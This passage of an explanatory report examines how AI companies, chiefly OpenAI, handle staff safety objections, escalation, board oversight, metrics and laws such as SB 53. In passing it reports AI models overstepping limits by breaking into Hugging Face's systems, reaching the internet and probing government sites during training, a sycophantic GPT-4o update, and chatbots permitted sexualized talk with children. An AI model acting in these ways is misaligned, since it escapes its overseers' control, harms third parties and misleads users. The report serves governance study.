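Korbak and colleagues also deny leaking to *The Information*, a technology news site that published an article about Astra's design on September 1. They had heard rumors that a board-level memo had been shared, but wrote that nobody at OpenAI had ever raised this with them.

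The two accounts overlap more than the public argument suggests. Wang agrees that she opened a message she should not have seen, and Korbak and Balesni agree that they worked closely with outsiders. The two sides dispute whether these actions broke the rules or justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had another reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not published its evidence, but this does not count heavily against it, since employers often keep such details private to protect the people involved or to prepare for a lawsuit. The researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. Outsiders do not have enough information to say who is right.

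To support the letter's claim about a chilling effect, Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal in September is grounds for dismissal in October, their former colleagues have to guess what is allowed. This could happen even if OpenAI was entirely justified, because employees who do not know which rule the three broke cannot tell which conversations are safe and may avoid all of them.

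There is little evidence that this has happened. The researchers had already left when they wrote the letter, and employees who were afraid to speak would be unlikely to say so publicly. OpenAI could check by comparing how many concerns staff raised in the months before and after the dismissals.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, which is one of the four groups in the pilot the company announced in November. The researchers' request for clear rules about working with outside safety organizations made sense whichever account is true. The pilot's protocol partly meets that request by covering discussions between evaluators and employees.

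Employees will also have judged these dismissals in light of earlier ones. In 2024 OpenAI fired two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. In both cases OpenAI gave a reason other than the person's views on safety, and that reason may have been true. But a tester who merely thinks retaliation is possible may still keep quiet about her objections.

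### When the objecting team is split up

A company can weaken an objection without dismissing anyone. Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026 is disputed, but both sides say that particular staff are responsible for specific risks. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had given responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the team was gone and told Constantin that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

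Both sides therefore accept that different leaders handle different risks, but they disagree about whether those leaders still form a team. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

The new arrangement could improve safety work, because a biology specialist inside a larger research group may hear about problems earlier. Constantin's concern is that no single team now has the whole picture, although Jain presumably does. An objection covering several risks also has to come from several leaders or from Jain herself. At GM, the people studying the airbags and the engineer who had changed the switch each had part of the answer, and it took an outsider to combine them.

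The reorganization came just weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and during preparations for a stock market listing, which invited suspicion. But companies reorganize often, and a change that looks like retaliation may have been planned for months. It is more useful to ask whether the old team had open objections and whether anyone took them over. If a tester asks for a new trial and her team then dissolves, the request will disappear without anyone rejecting it unless someone else takes responsibility for it.

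People also leave by choice, and then they can no longer object at release meetings. In August Axios listed four recent departures from OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Such departures can still put pressure on a company. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom thought OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it had not paused some of its work that month.

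### A petition addressed to the government

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a joint statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The statement initially had 1,134 signatures, and the total later grew to 1,171. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI, and Wang had coined the term "pacing".

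Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the request, and Stan (2026) notes in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that both companies officially endorsed it. That makes it hard to read as a revolt by staff whose own companies would not listen. The signatories wanted the option to slow down later and did not ask anyone to do so immediately.

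The petition is better evidence of a disagreement that no company forum can settle. The signatories wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. An employee who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast cannot settle that concern in a meeting about one model, because a colleague can always answer that a rival will launch anyway. Some signatories added personal comments much sharper than the joint statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that no single participant was willing to stop.

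OpenAI's staff could therefore criticize the industry openly in July, with their employer's approval. That doesn't show they could oppose one of the company's launches as easily. Objecting to a particular model may cost a colleague a bonus, a risk that doesn't arise when staff criticize a race that everyone is in.

### The case for limits on objection

Some limits on dissent are necessary. A reviewer who never has to stop objecting can block a launch indefinitely, which OpenAI's rule against filibustering is meant to prevent. More forums where anyone can raise a doubt may also slow a company without making it safer. GM's committees, for example, delayed a repair that would have saved lives.

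There are also good reasons for confidentiality. A report on how a model broke into another company's systems may help someone else do it, and evaluators' findings can reveal trade secrets or unfixed flaws. Korbak and colleagues accept part of this argument, writing that the leak to *The Information* had undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

Secrecy also makes public objections hard to assess. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind said in a public letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them for offering few details. The criticism was fair, since readers had little to check, but people bound by such agreements may have no lawful way to answer it. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications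 and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of highly advanced AI. A company can reasonably review research before publication to protect secrets, but a review that protects its image can easily look the same.

Someone has to decide. If people who lose an argument can reopen it every week, their colleagues will stop listening and take the next objection less seriously. A tester who has presented her evidence and received a reasoned answer should normally accept the decision unless she finds new evidence.

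These arguments justify limits on where, when and how often people object, but not leaving an employee with nowhere to raise a concern in full. For example, a rule against giving test results to journalists still lets her tell the committee everything. But if she cannot tell whether she may discuss the same results with an evaluator the company invited, the rule will also suppress conversations the company needs.

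### Telling a calm forum from a silenced one

A quiet meeting is good evidence of agreement only if people there usually say what they think. Suppose three members of a committee have serious doubts about a model, and each decides independently whether to speak. If each has an 80 percent chance of speaking, all three will stay silent less than 1 percent of the time. If each has only a 30 percent chance, all three will stay silent about a third of the time, and the chair could mistake their silence for agreement.

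People inside the company can look for signs of which kind of committee they have:

- Members' private opinions match what they say in the meeting. The chair can check this by asking for written views beforehand. If four people write that they have serious doubts and none of them mentions it, the committee is hiding a disagreement.
- Members can name a recent objection that changed a launch, and one that failed, along with the reason. If they remember only failures, new objections will probably dry up.
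- People who objected last year are still there, working on comparable projects and earning promotions at the usual rate. A few departures prove little, but a pattern deserves an explanation.
- When the chair rules a question out of scope, the minutes name the person who will take it and the date for an answer.
- Every agreed action has one owner, and the next meeting begins by checking whether that person has done it. This is the simplest protection against the GM nod.
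- Objections come up while there is still time to act on them. If they appear only in the last week, testers may be getting access too late, or waiting until they are desperate enough to speak.
- Staff do not have to go elsewhere to discuss the model's faults. Before the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI employees reportedly had a Slack channel about sycophancy. Such a channel can be a sensible place to work on a problem, but the people approving the launch need to know what is in it.

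## What happens when a dispute goes up to executives or the board?

A product lead who is tired of arguing with a tester can take the dispute to her own boss. The boss hears only her side, agrees with it and calls the head of safety, who has heard only the tester's side. The two managers then have the same dispute, and each has a subordinate to defend. The consultants Jeff Weiss and Jonathan Hughes warned against escalating disputes this way in *Want Collaboration?*, a 2005 *Harvard Business Review* article.

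Weiss and Hughes recommended joint escalation, in which managers refuse to hear a dispute until both sides present it together. The two sides then have to agree on a description of the problem, and sometimes they settle it while writing one. Weiss and Hughes reported that companies with this rule often saw fewer disputes reach senior managers. They also advised bosses to deal directly with each other and to explain the outcome to everyone it affects. Their evidence comes from work with clients and includes no controlled comparison.

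In a launch dispute, the joint statement could be a single page with the test results, the point in dispute and the downsides of each option. An executive could then see whether the two sides disagree about how often the safeguards fail or about whether that failure rate is acceptable. But the rule can put the weaker side at a disadvantage, because a product lead can win by delaying the page until after the launch. A tester therefore needs the right to escalate alone if the other side has not responded within, say, a day.

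### Deciding without agreement

Kathleen Eisenhardt studied major decisions at eight makers of small computers for *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989). The fast companies decided within about four months, while the slow ones took at least six and often more than a year. The fast companies took less time even though their executives considered more alternatives and used more up-to-date information.

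The fast companies also had a way to end arguments. Their executives first tried to agree. If they could not, the chief executive and the executive most affected decided, taking account of what the others had said. Eisenhardt called this "consensus with qualification". At the slow companies, executives tended to wait for agreement until a deadline or an outside event forced a decision.

The fast companies also performed better, though eight companies are too few to establish that speed was the reason. In a launch dispute, two executives can each claim to be the one most directly concerned, the head of product because it involves a product launch and the head of safety because it involves a risk. A company needs to choose between them before the dispute starts.

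### What an executive can learn from two advocates

A neutral adviser who writes one balanced report for an executive may produce less information than two teams arguing their own cases. *Advocates* (1999), by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, explains that the company cannot see how hard the adviser searched for evidence, so it can reward him only according to the decision that follows.

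Suppose that one piece of evidence would justify a wider launch than planned, and another would justify waiting. A neutral adviser who searches for either piece has a 50 percent chance of finding it. If he brings only one, the executive changes the plan and rewards him. If he brings both, they cancel out and the plan stays the same, so he gets no reward because he looks as if he had found nothing. An adviser who always searches for both has a 50 percent chance of a reward, while one who stops as soon as he finds something has a 75 percent chance. The neutral adviser therefore has a reason to hand in a one-sided report.

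Now suppose the company asks a tester to argue for waiting and a product lead to argue for the wider launch, and rewards whoever wins. The tester wins if she finds her evidence and the product lead does not find his, which has a 25 percent chance of happening. If she does not search, she has no chance of winning. The same is true for him, so both search, and the executive hears whatever they find.

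Advocates also have a reason to hide evidence that hurts their case. This does less damage in court, where two lawyers can often question the same witness. In a launch dispute, a product lead cannot easily rerun three weeks of tests, and a tester cannot look up what a large customer said in private. The argument for using opposed teams is therefore much stronger if each team can inspect the other's evidence.

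Passing a decision upward can also lose local knowledge. In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), Ricardo Alonso, Wouter Dessein and Niko Matouschek modeled two division managers who each know their own conditions but whose decisions have to fit together. The managers can talk to each other and decide for themselves, or report to headquarters and let it decide. Nobody can verify what they report, and each cares more about their own division than the other.

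In the model, managers are more truthful with each other and less truthful with headquarters when they have a greater need to coordinate. They expect headquarters to sacrifice their local needs to make the decisions fit together, so they exaggerate those needs to headquarters. If the managers' interests are close enough, they should keep the decision themselves no matter how important coordination is.

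If product and safety staff both want a coding assistant that never deletes the wrong files, they can probably work out the details themselves. They may disagree much more about whether to accept a small chance of a disaster. An executive then has good reason to make the decision, even though she knows less about the tests than they do.

### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. Thiokol made the shuttle's booster rockets, whose joints relied on rubber O-rings to hold in hot gas. The engineers feared the rings would seal badly in the cold. They recommended waiting until it was at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature at which the rings had flown, and the forecast was far colder.

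NASA managers on the conference call strongly challenged this advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued their case again. Then Jerald Mason, a senior executive, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers and told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people on board died.

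The presidential commission on the Challenger accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at the urging of NASA staff, to accommodate a major customer. The NASA officials who gave the final approval did not know that the engineers had objected, because the people who overruled the objection had not passed it on.

The engineers could also have presented stronger evidence. The discussion that night centered on flights with damaged O-rings, and one of those flights was in warm weather, so the link with cold looked doubtful. When the commission examined all the flights, it found damage after every launch below 61 degrees and after only 4 of the 21 launches at 61 or above. An executive who had asked about the undamaged flights might have seen the pattern before the launch.

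Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show it was ready to fly, but on that call it was trying to prove it wasn't ready. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA and Thiokol had come to accept O-ring damage as normal over many flights, and she disputes the popular view that the managers knowingly gambled with lives. If she is right, even honest managers following the usual rules could have made the same mistake.

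In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The damaged shuttle broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers again had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. An AI company could give one group sole power to waive its safety thresholds and protect that group's budget from the product side. The group would also need the power to order tests, because without pictures of the shuttle's wing, even an independent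 engineer could only have guessed at the damage.

### Does it help if the risk officer reports to the board?

Banks provide more cases than NASA. Many have a chief risk officer, who tracks how much the bank could lose and may have to oppose profitable business. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid studied 372 American banks for *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012). During the crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better stock returns and returns on equity (often smaller losses) than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The usual signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly had either no clear link with performance or a negative one.

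In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli also looked at the risk officer's standing. They scored the risk functions of just over 70 large American bank holding companies. A company scored higher if its risk officer was a senior executive whose pay was close to the chief executive's, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and met often. Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns, and less tail risk (smaller losses on their worst days) during it. Between 1995 and 2010, companies with higher scores in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next.

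But the reporting line could be a sign of caution instead of its source, because a cautious bank may both avoid risky loans and give its risk officer access to the board. The benefit of a strong risk officer could also be hidden, because a bank that plans to take more risk has more reason to hire one. Ellul and Yerramilli used the previous year's score, which made it less likely that a bad year had changed the score. They could not entirely rule out the influence of a cautious culture that lasts for decades.

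The evidence from banks still gives some support to a direct route to the board, particularly since two studies using different measures found results in the same direction. The benefit might be smaller at an AI company. A bank's risk officer can show directors a loss in dollars, and much of that loss would fall on the bank's own shareholders. A tester at an AI company often can't put a possible harm in dollars, and much of the harm would often fall on people other than the company's shareholders.

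### The board committee that asked for delays

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, gave rare sworn evidence of a board committee delaying an AI model. He testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. At other times, its requests for more data before its final review had delayed the model. He also said the committee had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by five critics of OpenAI's restructuring.

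OpenAI has not explained which models these were, how long they were delayed or what the committee was worried about. Executives may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it asked for delays only when they were already willing to wait. It would be easier to tell if OpenAI disclosed how many models the committee reviewed and whether a request had ever made OpenAI miss an announced release date.

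The requests for data may have been the more useful kind of delay, because the committee did not have to persuade anyone that the model was dangerous, and the company could end the delay by providing the data.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026). The committee depends on these employees and their managers for nearly everything it knows. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, testified that the company is the part that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit has the power to halt a release.

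It is also unclear what the committee knew before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On June 27, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After a server crashed, the company repaired it and resumed testing on July 7. The committee could not have disagreed with these decisions if nobody told it about them.

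In theory, the directors have better incentives than the executives, because on safety and security questions they must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore stockholders' financial interests. But nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical assessment. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety and joined in September 2026. Altman once sat on the committee, but he had left by the time The Verge questioned its independence in 2024.

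A board's last resort is to dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did to Sam Altman in November 2023. Helen Toner, then a director, testified that the reasons included concerns about his honesty and his resistance to board oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Employees protested, and Altman returned five days later (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder who had helped to remove him, supported his return to keep the company from collapsing. The power to halt a single release is narrower, but directors can use it without putting the whole company at risk.

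### When the chief executive is part of the dispute

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman had falsely told her the legal department considered a Deployment Safety Board review of a new model unnecessary. According to the fact-checking site Lenz, Murati found that Altman's statement did not match the view of Jason Kwon, then the general counsel. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) refers only to "a new AI model", but Keach Hagey had earlier identified it in the *Wall Street Journal* as GPT-4 Turbo.

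Accounts differ on what happened next. tokenfeed's *the ceo of the ai safety company allegedly lied about ai safety* reports that Murati made sure the model went to the board anyway. Musk's lawyers claimed that Altman had released the model without a review. Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. A false statement about legal advice can also be an honest mistake.

Murati discovered the discrepancy because she checked with Kwon herself. A busy executive might have taken Altman's word, and the company could have skipped the review without any argument. A written opinion from the legal department, sent to both Altman and Murati, would have prevented the confusion. Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written a memo accusing Altman of pitting executives against one another. If Altman did, joint meetings would have made it harder, because everyone would have heard the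 same thing.

Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had scolded product managers for launching chatbots too cautiously and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Horwitz also reported, in August 2025, that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff and the company's chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document containing the rules was authentic and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

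In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal documents that New Mexico had filed in a lawsuit against Meta. According to the filing, Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions although safety staff had warned that the companions could have sexual conversations. One employee wrote that staff had pushed for parental controls but managers refused, saying it was Zuckerberg's decision. Meta replied that the state had chosen the documents selectively and that Zuckerberg had wanted to keep explicit companions away from younger users. That month, Meta also announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters.

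If the filing is accurate, the employees lost the argument over parental controls without hearing the reasons from the person who made the decision. They also had no effective way to appeal, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so Meta's directors cannot easily overrule him.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped work that its own researchers wanted to continue. After the July break-in, it halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one by one and let some resume before others. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", which included the two-week halt to some reinforcement learning. Forlini described the episode as OpenAI's first pause in development for safety reasons, though work on customer products continued. The largest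 planned training run restarted on August 28.

OpenAI can evidently make such decisions quickly. On August 7, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. It also told the US administration it planned to delay the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

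Anthropic decided differently that month. It argued that its safeguards were strong enough to make a pause unnecessary and pointed to a 186-page risk report, as The Next Web noted. In February, it had weakened a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control it. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but it made that judgment after relaxing its rule on when to pause.

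The second pause came after another model in training reached the internet on September 20. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements after July had been insufficient.

The safety case for that training run was useful even though it was wrong. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI had written down its assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. When the model did reach it, staff could see which claim had failed, and nobody could argue that the company had roughly expected this.

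OpenAI then set two conditions for resuming. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out more simulated attacks. These conditions are easier to check than its public promise to resume once it was "confident" in its additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI added that it expected to pause again as AI develops.

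OpenAI's announcements did not name who ordered either pause or mention anyone who had argued against it. Both pauses followed an incident. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will accept a costly delay once a danger is visible, but weaker evidence of how they would treat a tester who predicts an incident. The company had let its testing continue in June, when it had seen only suspicious activity.

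### Who should settle the dispute?

The table compares three people or groups who might settle a launch dispute. The speeds are rough estimates, since companies do not publish them.

| Who decides | Incentive | Information | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product executive | Gains from the launch | Knows the customers and costs, but usually sees a summary of the tests | Hours |
| Chief executive | Answers for the whole company, under pressure from investors and rivals | Can question both sides, but may hear only what their managers pass on | Hours or days |
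| Board committee | At OpenAI, must put the mission first | Depends on reports from the company | Days or weeks |

In the earlier example of a flaw that would do $10 billion of harm, a delay was worthwhile for society if the chance of the flaw was above 0.6 percent, but for the company only above 6 percent. If the testers estimate the chance at 2 percent, a committee devoted to the mission would delay the model, while a chief executive who considers only the company would launch it.

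But suppose a manager shortens the testers' report and describes the risk as "well under 1 percent". The committee may then take the risk to be 0.3 percent and approve the launch too. Better incentives do not help much if information is lost or distorted before it reaches the committee, as happened with decision-makers before the Challenger launch. The committee should therefore receive the original test report and be able to question the person who wrote it.

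Who should decide depends on the dispute. A product executive can reasonably decide which features to drop to meet a safety requirement. The chief executive should decide whether to accept a serious residual risk, with the heads of product and safety present. In an emergency, the staff on duty should be able to stop a run themselves, and someone more senior can decide when to restart it.

A board committee is most useful when the chief executive wants to overrule safety reviewers. OpenAI could automatically send the committee every rejected recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group before the launch. The committee would then learn of a dispute without relying on chance or on a tester going over several bosses' heads.

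### When does escalation resolve a dispute?

One way to check whether a tester has received an answer is to ask her why the executive rejected her objection and what new evidence would reopen the question. After the private meeting at Thiokol, the engineers knew only that their managers had decided against them. By contrast, the researchers who raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra saw OpenAI change what it launched in response.

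A delay does not resolve a dispute by itself. The two-week delay settled this one if OpenAI's committee received the data it had asked for and found it convincing. If OpenAI launched the model with the same evidence it had before the delay, the objection is likely to come up again with the next model.

Sometimes an executive has to settle a dispute while the evidence is still unclear, because another test may take a year and users may be losing something valuable in the meantime. She can honestly tell the tester that she is accepting the risk he reported, rather than deny the risk and expect him to pretend he was wrong. If she puts her name on the decision and sets a date to review it, the tester knows when he can raise the matter again and with whom.

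## How could an outsider tell whether a forum works?

Outsiders can sometimes count the launches a company has blocked. OpenAI has canceled one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and the chair of its board's safety committee testified to two formal requests for delay. Nobody can judge from those figures how well OpenAI settles its disputes.

The number of launches a company blocks doesn't, on its own, show whether its forum works. Suppose two companies each launch 20 models and block none. At the first, testers work with the engineers from the start and find 30 faults, all of which the engineers fix before the final review. At the second, the committee gets a short summary two days before each launch and has no power to delay anything.

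A high count of blocked launches is just as hard to interpret. A committee may block five launches because it is strict or because product teams hide their problems until the last week. If regulators or investors rewarded a high count, a company could also submit a few hopeless models for its committee to reject.

### Five better measures

A forum could keep a log with one line for each objection, giving the date, the harm the objector expects, the decision and the reasons for it. Most of the measures below would come from that log.

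| Measure | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Objections recorded per launch | Whether staff raise doubts at all | The number also falls when engineers fix problems early |
| Share of objections that changed a launch | Whether objecting has any effect | Staff may raise only the objections they expect to win |
| Time from objection to decision | Whether staff get an answer while the launch can still change | An average leaves out objections that nobody answered |
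| Overruled objections later borne out | Whether leaders overrule the wrong objections | The worst harms may be too rare or too slow to show up |
| Time given for testing | Whether testers had a fair chance to find a problem | Testers may have enough days but too little access |

The first two measures are most useful together. If staff record 50 objections and leaders change one launch, people are speaking up but having little effect. When staff record only two objections and win both, they may have learned to keep quiet about the ones they are less sure of. An anonymous survey asking how many serious doubts people had kept to themselves would help show whether this is happening.

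METR (2025) published something close to the second measure after reviewing how OpenAI had tested its open-weight model. OpenAI carried out five of METR's six most urgent recommendations (83 percent) and partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High risk. It carried out eight of all 17 recommendations (47 percent). OpenAI could truthfully report either percentage. To prevent that kind of choice, a forum should grade objections by seriousness when they arrive, before anyone knows which will succeed.

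The average time to a decision can miss the worst delays because it leaves out objections that are still open. If a committee answers nine objections in two days each and leaves a tenth open for 200 days, its average is two days. The log should therefore list open objections separately, with their age.

Testing time should be measured from when testers have both the model and the access they need until the company makes its decision. One figure per model is not enough, because a company could give testers a month before release but no time before training or internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

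### What 40 launches can and cannot prove

Suppose a company launches 40 models, and ten draw objections. Leaders change two of those launches and overrule the objections to the other eight, two of which later cause the harm the objector predicted. Of the 30 launches without an objection, one leads to an incident.

The rate of harm is 25 percent (2 in 8) after an overruled objection and about 3 percent (1 in 30) after no objection. This suggests that the objectors can recognize a risky launch and that leaders should listen to them more.

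Leaders should not necessarily have accepted every objection, since six of the eight launches went ahead without the predicted harm. Delaying all eight would have prevented at most two harms, or one for every four delays. That would be worthwhile if the harm were a disaster, but not if it were a week of complaints.

The numbers are also small enough that luck could explain them. If objections had nothing to do with risk and the three incidents fell at random among the 38 launches, at least two would land among the eight launches that followed an overruled objection about 11 percent of the time. With one fewer incident among those eight, the incident rate after an overruled objection would drop to 12.5 percent, and chance alone would put at least one of the two remaining incidents in that group 38 percent of the time.

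At 95 percent confidence, the true rate of harm could be anywhere from 3 to 65 percent after an overruled objection, and from almost zero to 17 percent after no objection. If the observed rates held over 120 launches, the chance of seeing such a pattern by luck would fall to about 0.3 percent. But a company may need many years to make 120 major launches, and by then its models, staff and rules will have changed. Companies could reach that number sooner by pooling their records, provided they all defined an objection and an incident in the same way.

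The comparison would still have problems with more launches. People may look harder for trouble in a model that someone warned about. A vague objection, such as "users may misuse this", will come true for almost any model, so objectors should write down the specific harm they expect and by when. Someone from neither team should then judge whether it happened. The two launches that the company changed may be the forum's greatest successes, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the changes.

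### What the law requires

Neither California's frontier AI law, SB 53, nor the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to publish any of the five measures, though both have provisions on how a company makes its decisions.

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the internal governance practices that ensure staff follow these steps. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and of how much it involved outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security details. The public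 can therefore learn that a review took place without learning whether any reviewers opposed the launch.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less in those frameworks. Not For Private Gain points out that the law exposes OpenAI to penalties if it breaks its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the critics consider a weaker version of the *Preparedness Framework*. The older document provides for outside evaluations and tests of safeguards, for example, while the newer one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

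The Midas Project has complained about missing risk tiers, and OpenAI disputes the complaint. Critics have also claimed that the release of the GPT-5.3-Codex model broke the law.

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not prevent them from reporting, or punish them for reporting, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power over them or power to investigate the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for a catastrophe is about the same as in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example more than 50 deaths in a single incident.

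These rules probably would not have covered a tester who objected to the flattering GPT-4o update, because the harm she feared was too small. The list of recipients also leaves out journalists and outside evaluators, so it would not clearly cover the contacts with METR that Tomek Korbak described after his dismissal from OpenAI. Other employment laws may still protect people in these situations.

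Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported a concern every month, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. They should therefore already have the dates needed to calculate how long each decision took after an objection, at least for the gravest concerns. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymized totals of the employee reports the office has reviewed, which will give outsiders a first official count, though only of concerns that employees reported outside the company.

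Some companies had policies of this kind before the law. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* promises not to tolerate retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith, and encourages them to start with ordinary discussion. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, has listed xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as not having published their policies, but the list is undated and they may have done so since.

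The European code is voluntary, but following it is a recognized way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to divide responsibility for severe risks into four parts. Some people oversee the risks, some own them, some support and monitor the owners, and some check independently that the system works, as internal auditors do. A company that does this properly cannot leave a risk without an owner, as General Motors did with its ignition switch.

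The code also calls for a healthy risk culture and lists unusually concrete signs of one: staff can challenge decisions about risk, the people who assess risks are independent enough to be unbiased, employees say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, and people use the company's reporting channels and see it act on what they report. An outsider would learn far more about a forum from those survey results than from its written rules.

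Signatories must also explain to the EU's AI Office how they decided to go ahead with a model, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. Because the office sees explanations from several companies, it is well placed to compare them. The public sees much less. OpenAI, for example, describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the publicly available summary of a separate European safety framework. Under the AI Act, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since August 2, 2026, by up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

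### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An outside evaluator working inside the company could check more than a regulator who reads its reports. On September 12, 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. A pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce followed on November 16.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. Transluce staff have six weeks at OpenAI, from early December, to examine the company's own tests for deception and similar behavior. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and pays for computing, but it does not pay Transluce.

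Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of confidential information. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board receives the full version. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to executives and the committee, or raise a concern with the committee directly if that fails.

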